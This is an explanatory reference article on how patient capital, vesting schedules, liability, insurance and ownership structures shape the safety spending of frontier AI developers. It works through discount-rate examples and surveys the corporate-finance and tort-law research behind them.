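# Patient capital and long-horizon incentive design for AI developers

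## What a long horizon is and who owns the AI developers now

Patient capital is money from investors who can wait many years for a return. Long-horizon incentive design means arranging pay, share ownership and voting rights so that the people who run a company gain or lose from the long-term results of their decisions. Both ideas come from corporate finance, and most of the evidence about them concerns companies outside AI. People now apply them to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The worry is that a developer could save money this year by skimping on testing or security, and any resulting accident or theft may come when other people run the company and own its shares.

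A decision-maker's horizon is how far ahead they count gains and losses (the cut-off) and how much less they count them for each year of delay (the discount rate).

### Why a short horizon cuts safety spending

Suppose the managers of a developer worth $400 billion are considering a safety measure that costs $1 billion now, such as much stronger protection against theft of its models. The measure would lower by one percentage point the chance of a disaster, eight years from now, that would destroy half the company's value. One percent of $200 billion is $2 billion, so on average the measure would save the owners $2 billion in year eight.

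To compare that saving with a cost today, the managers divide it by (1 + r)^8, where r is the yearly return they demand for waiting. At 5% a year, the saving is worth about $1.35 billion today and the measure pays for itself. At 15%, it is worth about $0.65 billion and the managers turn the measure down. The decision changes at roughly 9%. A cut-off can exclude the saving at any discount rate. For example, a chief executive who expects to leave and sell every share in year four counts none of it.

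However, when that chief executive sells, a buyer who knew about the measure would pay more because of it. With four years still to run, and at the 5% rate, the saving would add about $1.65 billion to the company's value. The departing executive would then approve the measure after all, because the next owner looks further ahead. A short horizon therefore does harm when buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one. Safety work is hard to see from outside, and the accounts show its $1 billion cost but not the theft it prevented.

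The sum also covers only the company's own losses; harm to outsiders stays out of it however long the horizon.

### Whose horizon matters

A company has no horizon of its own. The people inside and behind it do, and different mechanisms reach different people.

Executives make the spending decisions, and pay rules affect them through vesting (the schedule on which granted shares become their own), clawbacks (which recover pay already received) and bonuses that depend on safety results. These rules have much less influence on founders who already own billions of dollars of stock. Staff often hold restricted stock units, which are promises of shares delivered after they have stayed long enough, so their horizon also depends on vesting and on the rules about when they may sell.

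The next group is investors who hold shares directly, such as venture funds, cloud providers and state-owned sovereign wealth funds. They differ a good deal in how long they can wait for a return. A developer can choose among them when it raises money, and it can reward those who stay, for instance through tenure voting, which gives more votes per share to investors who have held their shares for a set time.

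Fund managers invest other people's money, and a client who reviews the results every year gives them a reason to look one year ahead. To change that, the contract between manager and client would have to change. A thirty-year-old paying into a pension has a horizon of decades but almost no say, because that long-term interest reaches the developer only if the pension fund and its manager act on it, by voting or talking with directors. One of them taking a short-term view is enough to prevent this. A manager who fears losing the client next spring will press for results by then, however young the savers are.

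### Whether companies are short-termist at all

Economists and lawyers have not settled whether companies neglect the future. The best-known evidence that they do is a survey of US finance chiefs by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). To meet an earnings target, a large majority said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research or maintenance, and more than half said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's long-run value. Safety testing is also discretionary spending. However, the finance chiefs were describing hypothetical choices, and the question about delaying a project involved only a small loss.

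In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared the investment behaviour of listed US companies with that of private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested more and responded more strongly when investment opportunities improved.

In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), Steven Kaplan, a finance economist at the University of Chicago, disputed the claim that US companies are too focused on the short term. Critics have made this claim for decades, he argued, so if they were right, US corporate profits should have fallen by now, but they have stayed high. Investors also keep funding young companies whose profits are many years away. The Harvard law professor Mark Roe has similarly argued that research spending across the US economy has not collapsed, and that private companies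 can take up opportunities that listed companies pass over. Roe adds that much of what people blame on short horizons, such as pollution, happens because companies don't have to pay for the harm they do to others.

The AI industry gives Kaplan some support. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.2 billion (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*). Buyers thus paid more than forty times annual revenue at that rate, which nobody would do for next quarter's profits. But investors can be patient about revenue without being patient about risk. They can count sales fifteen years out and give no weight to an accident in year eight, if nothing the company publishes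 shows how likely the accident is. Kaplan's test has the same flaw, because companies could also show high profits if they had skipped a precaution and not yet had the accident, or if the losses from their accidents fell on others.

### How to read the evidence

A recurring problem for studies in this field is that patient investors pick patient companies. If companies with long-term owners spend more on research, the owners may have caused the spending, or they may have invested because of it.

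Companies with several classes of share usually let their founders keep most of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public in the US since 1980. Over their first three years, those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The gap could exist because founders who cannot lose a vote plan further ahead and do better for it. It could also exist because only the founders of the most sought-after companies can sell shares on such terms, and their companies would have done well under any voting rules. The same doubt applies to the comparison of private and listed companies, since founders who plan far ahead may be the ones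 who decline to list.

Researchers have two standard ways around this. One is a difference-in-differences study, which needs a change that affects some companies but not others. For example, one country might give long-term shareholders extra votes while its neighbour does not. If research spending then rises over five years from 4% to 6% of revenue in the first country and from 4.5% to 5.5% in the second, the law's estimated effect is the first country's two-point rise minus the second's one-point rise, or one percentage point. This works only if spending in both countries would have moved in parallel without the law. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether spending moved in parallel before the law.

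A regression discontinuity study compares cases just above and just below a threshold. Suppose shareholders at hundreds of companies vote on whether to lengthen executives' pay schedules, and a proposal needs more than half the votes to pass. A company where the proposal won 51% is probably much like one where it won 49%, since only a few votes decided the outcome. If the narrow winners later spend more on research than the narrow losers, the pay change is the likely reason. This method covers only close votes, so it reveals little about a company where a founder could block the proposal outright.

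There are too few AI developers for either method to work on them, so causal evidence has to come from other industries. Anyone who applies that evidence to AI developers must argue that they would respond the same way.

### Who owns the developers in December 2026

Anthropic is the newest listed developer. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, with an offer price of $83. The public offering raised about $93.5 billion, including about $1.9 billion for existing shareholders who sold shares (Anthropic, 2026). A private sale to seven technology companies raised another $26 billion. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to a fifth of the offered shares for retail investors.

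It is a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. It also has five classes of share, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders' ordinary holdings | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
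| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |

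The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It picks four of the company's seven directors, and the general vote picks the other three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The founders' single share outweighs all the Class A shares combined, so the founders fill those three seats when they agree among themselves. If most of them cannot agree, Lichtenberg explains, their share follows the split among Class A holders. The founders' share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reads Anthropic's S-1 filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he expects the trust to run the company once enough founders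 have gone, and judges it a sound governance body without much focus on safety.

The public's weak voting power matters most for the question of horizons. Lichtenberg quotes a passage of the filing in which Anthropic warned buyers that Class A votes will generally not change the result of a shareholder vote. Short-term shareholders therefore cannot vote out managers for spending too much on safety. They can still sell, and a falling price makes staff shares worth less and new capital more expensive. More expensive capital could hurt Anthropic because it has large bills to pay. Zinner puts its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The November sale comfortably covers that first year, but the rest will have to come from revenue or investors.

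Two other developers belong to much larger listed groups. xAI is part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which pitched itself to investors as an AI-focused space company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). SpaceX raised $85 billion when it went public in mid-2026. Its valuation jumped to $1.8 trillion and then quickly fell (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Google. Outsiders cannot buy shares in either developer on its own, so a shareholder who cares about DeepMind's safety work has to hold and vote shares in Alphabet as a whole. Google also owns 13.4% of Anthropic, a rival developer, compared with Amazon's 14.6%, all in non-voting shares.

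OpenAI is still private. When it restructured in October 2025, its charity, the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% and Microsoft 27%, but those percentages are out of date because the company has since raised more money. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If OpenAI issued shares for all of it at that price, the new shares make up about 13% of the enlarged company, and earlier holders who did not buy more own correspondingly less. A further $11 billion came in at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The Foundation's holding was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by The New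 York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

Bracy (2026), a critic of the arrangement, explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special share gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the board. Bracy points out that the Foundation could sell that whole stake and keep control. OpenAI calls this share Class N, but Anthropic uses the same letter for shares with no vote.

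OpenAI filed confidential papers for a listing in June 2026 but said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out listing that year. He told Fortune that safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment". In the same interview he defended OpenAI's complicated structure, saying the company must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Safety may not have been the only reason to wait. Ma notes that markets were volatile and that SpaceX's listing had strongly influenced OpenAI's thinking in June. OpenAI now plans to list in 2027.

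## Working out which losses a longer horizon would make a company count

Before choosing a pay rule or an investor, a designer needs to know which harms a more patient company would take into account. Patience doesn't make a company give more weight to losses that fall on other people, so the designer starts by working out who would bear each loss.

| Kind of loss | Example | Effect of a longer horizon |
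|---|---|---|
| Delayed company loss | Thieves copy a model and sell access cheaply, and the developer loses customers for years | The company gives the loss more weight |
| Outside loss | Criminals use the stolen model to break into hospitals, and no court makes the developer pay | None |
| Unpayable loss | Someone uses the stolen model to start a pandemic that kills millions | Small, because the company can lose no more than it owns |

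An outside loss, which economists call an externality, is one that a company's conduct imposes on people who are neither its owners nor its customers. As the table shows, a single theft could cause every kind of loss. The designer therefore has to split each event into parts and ask who would pay for each part, when, and with what money.

Whether a loss falls on the company or on outsiders can change. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, mentions the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case brought by authors. Any cost to those authors was an outside loss until their lawsuit made it a loss for the company.

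### The most a company will spend

For a company that counts only its owners' money, the most it will spend today on a safety measure is:

**(cut in probability) × min(loss it must bear, its assets) ÷ (1 + r)^t**

Here "min" means the smaller of the two amounts, r is the discount rate, and t is the number of years until the loss. "Assets" means everything the owners stand to lose, which for the imaginary developer is its full value of $400 billion.

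Suppose first that a $1 billion measure cuts by 5 percentage points the chance of a $40 billion loss to the company in year six. This reduces the expected loss by $2 billion. At a 5% discount rate, that reduction is worth $1.49 billion today, so the managers pay for the measure. At 20%, it is worth $0.67 billion, so they refuse. The decision changes at about 12%. In this case the decision depends on how patient the managers are, so the mechanisms in the rest of this reference could change it.

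Now suppose another measure makes a $5 trillion harm to society as a whole 0.5 percentage points less likely. Society gains $25 billion on average, before discounting. The company can lose at most $400 billion, so it counts at most 0.5% of that, or $2 billion, even if its managers don't discount the future at all. They would reject the measure if it cost $3 billion, although society would gain more than eight times that amount.

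If both disasters would come in year six, the two measures are worth the same to the owners at every discount rate, even though the second prevents, on average, more than twelve times as much harm.

Nobody can measure the cut in probability well, because no developer has a record of past catastrophes to estimate it from. If the true figure in the second case were 0.05 points, society's gain would fall to $2.5 billion and the company's limit to $0.2 billion, but the company would still count 8% of the benefit. A designer can therefore know roughly how large the gap is without knowing how likely the disaster is.

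The more a company is worth, the more of the loss its owners would count. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reports a value somewhat below the $1.5 trillion in other reports. With $1.3 trillion at stake, the owners would count up to $6.5 billion of the $25 billion, still only about a quarter, assuming the disaster would destroy the whole company. If nobody could trace the harm to the developer, its owners might lose nothing, and would then spend nothing to prevent it.

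Directors can choose to spend more than the formula allows. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, so its directors may lawfully approve the $3 billion measure. However, Delaware law gives the people affected no right to sue if the directors reject it.

### The judgment-proof problem

The "min" in the formula comes from the economics of accidents. Lawyers call people judgment-proof when they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this changes their behaviour. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because they would lose all $30,000 either way.

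In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and ℓ is the harm. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)ℓ, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But someone whose assets y are smaller than ℓ, and who considers only the average outcome, will minimise x + p(x)y and so take too little care. For the imaginary developer and the $5 trillion harm, society would want another billion dollars spent on safety as long as it cut the chance of disaster by at least 0.02 percentage points, but the company would stop once another billion cut it by less than 0.25 points.

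Judgment-proof companies also take on too many dangerous activities. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it has only $100 million to lose.

Limited liability has the same effect on shareholders. They keep all the gains but can lose no more than their shares are worth. Their shares therefore resemble an option, a contract that pays its holder if a price goes up and costs nothing further if it goes down. Suppose the developer can release a model before finishing its safety tests, with a 99% chance of gaining $20 billion and a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes out the company and does $5 trillion of damage in all. On average, the owners gain $15.8 billion (99% of $20 billion, less 1% of the company's $400 billion value), while society loses $30.2 billion. These figures involve no discounting,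 so more patient owners would make the same choice. Owners of a developer worth only $10 billion would have even less reason to hesitate.

The cap also removes any reward for making a disaster smaller. A measure that would cut the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion is worth nothing to the owners, because they lose $400 billion in both cases. Emergency shutdown plans and early warnings to governments may well be such measures.

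Victims could collect much less than the owners lose. Most of a developer's market value consists of hopes for future profit, which would vanish after a disaster. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand before the listing at $131 billion, a small part of its market value. Suppliers and lenders would want that money too. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, and that missing a payment on one could trigger defaults on others. If an accident drove customers away, these obligations could use up the money before any victim won in court.

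### When nobody is left to pay or collect

Even the $400 billion no longer counts in the very worst outcomes. Levine (2025), in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, observes that if AI wipes out humanity, nobody will be left to sue, so nobody will pay damages.

Pay in shares has the same problem for a different reason. A share is worth something only if people survive to own it and spend the proceeds, and the same is true of a government bond, a rival's share or cash in the bank. A measure that lowers the chance of human extinction raises the chance that each of these will be useful by the same amount. Investors therefore have no financial reason to pay more for shares in the developer that took the measure, and an executive who holds those shares is not rewarded for it. Moving the vesting date from year four to year ten doesn't change this, because the shares would be worthless after an extinction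 in either case.

Executives and investors want to go on living, which may be a strong reason to be careful, but they already have that reason whatever their pay contract.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so bad that compensation would be impossible. If he is right, the kind of loss that a longer horizon addresses best is a small part of the expected harm.

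### How rivals can push a patient company

A company with a long horizon may still rush if delay would let a competitor get ahead. Anthropic has warned investors that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model when test results warrant it, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relations (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Mills reports that Anthropic has also acknowledged that its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

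In a market where an early lead lasts for decades, lengthening managers' horizon could increase the pressure on them to hurry. Suppose a few months' delay would let a rival permanently take customers worth $3 billion a year in profit. The present value of that loss is $3 billion divided by the discount rate, which is $15 billion at 20% and $60 billion at 5%. The loss therefore counts four times as much at the lower rate, whereas the same change in rate only a little more than doubled the value of the safety measure in the first worked case.

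Delay may also improve public safety less than the managers hope. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model next month, the delay only slightly lowers the public's chance of suffering a disaster.

Mowshowitz finds both ideas in Anthropic's filing. On his reading, the company's plan depends on AI that improves itself, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't develop such AI. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the rest of its proposals for pacing AI development to apply across the industry.

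### Owners who hold a piece of everything

Some shareholders arguably do count losses outside the company. In *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), James Hawley and Andrew Williams described large, diversified funds as "universal owners". A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies may own part of the developer, part of a hospital chain that criminals attack using the developer's model, and part of the company that insures the hospitals. The fund would then bear some of the losses from the attack, even if they never appeared in the developer's accounts.

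Such a fund can't avoid the problem by selling shares either. IEEFA (2024), an energy-finance research institute, points out that universal owners cannot avoid risks to the whole economic system and so have to try to reduce them. It cites an estimate by the business school EDHEC that climate change could lower world share values by about 40%.

Madison Condon, a law professor, developed the argument in *Externalities and the common owner*. Condon asked why investors would press oil companies to cut emissions if shareholders want only profit from each company. Shell promised in 2018 to cut its carbon footprint by 20% by 2035 and by half by 2050, and investors with more than $34 trillion joined a campaign, Climate Action 100+, to win similar promises from other companies. Condon answered that diversified investors care about their whole portfolio. By 2017 institutions held about 78% of the Russell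 3000, an index of large and small US listed companies.

Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, including the imaginary developer, and that $2 trillion of the $5 trillion harm would fall on listed companies. The fund would bear $100 billion of that harm, so its share of the measure's benefit is 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million. Its share of the measure's $3 billion cost is $150 million. The fund should therefore want the developer to spend the money, even though an investor who owned only the developer would object. It should also worry less about the race, since a fund that owns both Anthropic and Alphabet loses little when one takes customers from the other.

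Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar, presented this reasoning fairly in ProMarket (2022) before questioning it. It replaces "shareholder primacy", in which managers serve the owners of one company, with "portfolio primacy", in which they serve those owners' whole portfolios. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), he raised three objections to it in the case of climate change.

He argued that funds can influence few of the companies that matter, because most companies, including most carbon emitters, are private or have a controlling shareholder. This objection is stronger for AI, because OpenAI is private and public shareholders in Anthropic cannot outvote its founders. AI is easier in one respect, since a fund would have to watch only a handful of developers instead of thousands of emitters, but that helps little if those developers can ignore the fund.

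His next objection is that index funds bear only a fraction of the social cost. The fund in the example would support a measure costing up to $10 billion, which is more than the $2 billion the company would spend but less than the $25 billion that would be justified for society. Deaths, lost wages and damage to governments and private firms don't appear in the fund's portfolio. The fund's manager has an even weaker motive. If the manager charges 0.05% of assets a year, the fund's net gain of $350 million brings in $175,000 of extra annual fees, which might pay for one analyst.

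The last problem is legal, because one manager runs dozens of funds with different holdings and owes a duty to the investors in each. A technology fund that holds the developer but no hospitals would pay for the measure and get little back. A manager who pressed for it would be helping some clients at the expense of others.

In *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, Gosling (2024) proposed two tests for whether a universal owner should pursue a goal: whether achieving it would make the whole portfolio more valuable, and whether investors can bring it about. Gosling applied them to limiting warming to 1.5°C and found it uncertain that this goal was financially best for a portfolio. Gosling also thought investors had limited power to achieve it in any case.

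The first test is also hard to apply to AI. A diversified fund owns the chipmakers, cloud companies and employers that expect to profit from faster AI, so it might knowingly accept a risk of disaster in return for growth. Diversification also doesn't protect the fund against a loss too large to compensate, such as extinction, because all its holdings would become worthless at once.

In theory, universal owners therefore narrow the gap, but mostly for damage that other listed companies would suffer. The section on shareholder engagement covers whether engagement by diversified funds changes what AI developers do.

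### Making the developer liable

Liability changes the term in the formula that patience does not affect, the loss the company must bear. In the first worked case, suppose the $40 billion harm falls on outsiders. With no liability, the developer counts none of it at any discount rate. With full liability and a 20% rate, it counts $0.67 billion and still refuses the $1 billion measure. It pays for the measure only if it faces liability and uses a rate below about 12%. Lengthening executives' horizons and making developers liable will therefore each achieve more where the other is already in place.

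In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The law already applies this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Under ordinary negligence law, victims must prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when few people outside the company know what careful training of a frontier model involves.

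Shavell's model gives a reason to hesitate about strict liability, because negligence can create stronger incentives when a company is judgment-proof. Suppose a $3 billion measure would lower the chance of the $5 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the measure would save the owners at most $2 billion in expected losses, so they would refuse it. Under negligence, if courts regard the measure as reasonable care, adopting it would free the company from liability and remove an expected loss of $4 billion, so the owners would accept it. But this works only if courts know which measures to demand, and for AI they may not know until after the first bad accidents.

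Neither rule covers harms that nobody could pay for. Weil proposes charging for them early, through punitive damages in smaller cases. If a developer's conduct creates a 10% chance of a $1 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of the catastrophe is $5 billion. A court could order the developer to pay $1 billion in compensation plus $50 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happens. Since that accident has a 10% chance of happening, the expected punitive damages are also $5 billion. The company would therefore face the expected cost of the catastrophe while it still has money to pay and people are alive to collect.

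The method works only if smaller accidents are fairly common. If the smaller accident had only a 0.5% chance, the punitive award would have to be $1 trillion, more than the hypothetical developer is worth. Weil also acknowledges that current US law greatly restricts punitive damages, so courts or legislatures would have to change it.

A discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* raised a subtler worry. Developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that attract punitive damages without doing much to prevent catastrophe. The public would then lose the warning those accidents provide while still facing the danger. Weil agreed that this could happen, so he wants the award to depend heavily on how much efforts to prevent that kind of accident also lower the risk of catastrophe. Under this rule, a developer would owe a large award if its model copied itself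 onto outside computers and a small one if its model libelled someone. Courts would need expert evidence to tell such cases apart, and experts would probably disagree.

Lawyers also disagree about how much liability can achieve. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate properly. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be central because it directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI. Weil has a good case for harms that are delayed but that the developer could pay for, since the developer knows more than a regulator about which precautions are cheap. For catastrophes, his scheme depends on an untested kind of award, and relying on that alone would be risky.

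### Requiring insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a February 2026 talk at Harvard Law School, Weil also proposed compulsory insurance, with more cover required as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. Developers would not buy enough voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses they could not pay themselves. In Shavell's example, that part is 70% for a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability. For the imaginary developer and the $5 trillion harm, it is 92%.

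Compulsory insurance can make a company act on a longer horizon. Suppose the developer must insure the $40 billion liability with an insurer that discounts at 5%. Without the safety measure, the insurer charges about $1.49 billion more today. Managers who discount at 20% would refuse to spend $1 billion on the measure if the company were uninsured, but they will spend it to avoid the higher premium. For this to work, the policy has to cover harm from today's conduct whenever it appears. If it covers only claims made this year, the managers can still ignore harm that appears in year six.

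The insurer also has to see what the developer is doing. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they can't. His earlier paper describes a utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The utility may skip better staff training if the training would not lower its premium, whereas without insurance it would have its own $200 million at risk. An insurer can check whether a developer keeps its models on secure servers, but would find it much harder to judge whether the developer's researchers took a worrying test result seriously.

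LawAI, a legal research institute, is more hopeful about what insurers can do. Once insurers have sold a policy, they make more money if fewer accidents happen, which is why car insurers have paid for safety training, devices that monitor driving and research into headlights. But LawAI stresses that insurers can bear only as much risk as their capital allows, and that very uneven losses require a lot of capital.

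Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that a severe AI incident could cause harm that one insurer, or even the entire insurance industry, lacks the capacity or expertise to cover, EconoTimes reports. The largest losses may therefore go unpaid. Readers disagree about how frank the prospectus is. Mills calls its risk warnings, which include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", the wildest in the history of public offerings, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger quite a lot and mentions human extinction only briefly.

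Insurance did not fully pay for even a much smaller loss, the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers, and some of the money was to come from Anthropic's own funds (Semafor). Sellers adds that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

Insurers have little historical data on which to base a price, which AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes as the core difficulty. Sceptics note that insurers are still struggling with cyberattacks after two decades. Optimists suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds could spread large losses among many investors, though probably not losses of trillions of dollars.

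CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI losses too large for private insurers. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act, the US law under which nuclear operators buy private insurance and share larger losses among themselves. A backstop would ensure that victims got paid. But if taxpayers provided it for free, it would reduce the developer's own losses and so weaken its incentive to prevent accidents. To preserve that incentive, developers would have to pay a premium that rises with the danger of their models.

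### Rules that apply before the harm

Shavell also considers making other parties liable, such as a parent company, if they have money at stake and can control what the injurer does. DeepMind and xAI both belong to larger groups, so how much either stands to lose could depend on whether courts let claimants collect from the parent. A government could instead require a company to hold a minimum level of assets before training frontier models. That would keep out weakly funded developers, including some careful ones, and no plausible minimum would cover $5 trillion.

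Safety regulation is the most direct answer to losses a company can't pay for, because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay. A regulator can require a developer to secure its models or pass certain tests before release, whatever the developer's discount rate and whether or not anyone could sue afterwards. But Shavell notes that a regulator can only require precautions it knows about, and that a company that follows every rule still pays nothing for the danger that remains, so it may do too much of the risky activity. He adds that the threat of prison may deter people who have no more money to lose.

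Regulators would also need to know more about possible harm to outsiders than developers now have to publish. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote at length about risks to its shareholders and said little about risks to everyone else. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks to shareholders because it exists to protect investors. Chakravorti wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus, for the public.

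## Setting vesting and holding periods for executives and staff

A longer horizon does the most good where the company itself will later bear the loss, and a board can lengthen an executive's horizon by delaying their pay. Shares are the obvious part to delay. According to figures from Olin Business School's *Establishing an Executive Pay Duration Measure*, shares and share options made up nearly four-fifths of average chief executive pay in the S&P 1500, an index of US listed companies, between 2006 and 2009.

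A board that grants shares has to decide how long they take to vest, whether they vest gradually or all at once, and how long the executive must keep them afterwards, including after leaving. It also has to decide whether executives may hedge against a fall in the share price, and whom the rules cover.

### How long, and how to measure it

Pay duration is the average time until each part of a pay package vests, weighted by value. Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2012), in *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation*, adapted it from a measure that bond investors use. The formula is:

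**Pay duration = sum of (value of each part × years until it vests) ÷ total pay**

Pay duration counts salary and bonus as zero years. Suppose an executive receives $1 million in salary and $9 million in shares that vest in equal quarterly instalments over four years. The first instalment vests after three months and the last after four years, so the average wait is 2.125 years. Shares are 90% of the package, so the pay duration is about 1.9 years. (Gopalan and colleagues assume yearly instalments, which would give a pay duration of 2.25 years.) If all the shares vested together after ten years, the pay duration would be 9 years.

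A "four-year" schedule makes the executive wait less than two years on average. The wait in actual pay packages in 2006–09 was even shorter, about 1.44 years for chief executives and 1.22 years for executives as a whole. Gopalan told Olin Business School that companies' projects typically last five to ten years. Companies in industries with long projects, such as defence and utilities, paid executives over longer periods than other companies did.

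Gopalan and colleagues also found that companies with shorter pay durations used more accounting adjustments that bring future profits into the present. The link was stronger at small and young companies, where investors find it harder to check the accounts.

Pay duration measures the wait until shares vest, on the assumption that executives can sell them then. If a board makes executives hold vested shares for another five years, they wait longer to sell but their pay duration stays the same. A designer should therefore also count the years until executives may sell.

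### One date or many

A single vesting date keeps all the shares at risk until then, but it gives the executive a strong incentive to push up the share price just before that date. Vesting in instalments weakens this incentive but usually releases some shares early. A board can largely avoid both problems by starting the instalments late. The table compares three schedules for the $10 million package, with shares valued at the grant date.

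| Schedule | Pay duration | Vesting on any one date | Unvested at the end of year eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly over four years | 1.9 years | $0.56 million | Nothing |
| Yearly from year six to year ten | 7.2 years | $1.8 million | $3.6 million |
| Single date in year ten | 9 years | $9 million | $9 million |

If a disaster halved the company's value at the end of year eight, an executive on the quarterly schedule could have sold everything four years earlier.

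### What executives do when their shares are about to vest

In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) found that companies increased investment less when more of their chief executive's shares and options were due to vest. Across 26,724 quarters at US companies, when the amount vesting in a quarter was one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical variation), annual growth in research and capital spending was lower by 0.2% of the company's assets. That is 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company. The study used vesting rather than share sales because a chief executive who sells may know that business is about to weaken, and the same knowledge could lead them to cut investment. Vesting dates help get around this problem because boards had mostly fixed them years before.

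The cuts may have been sensible if the chief executives had been investing too much. Edmans and colleagues found no improvement in costs or sales, which counts against that explanation, but they could not tell whether the cancelled projects were good. The result also held for grants at least two years old. Few boards can forecast a weak quarter that far ahead, so they probably had not scheduled vesting for quarters with few investment opportunities.

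A new accounting rule provided a cleaner test because it took effect at different times for different companies, depending on when their financial year ended, which had little to do with their prospects. The rule required US companies to count unvested options as an expense, and 723 of them avoided the charge by letting their chief executives' options vest immediately. Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, found that companies cut investment, by $14 million at the median company, when they brought vesting forward. Over the next year their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

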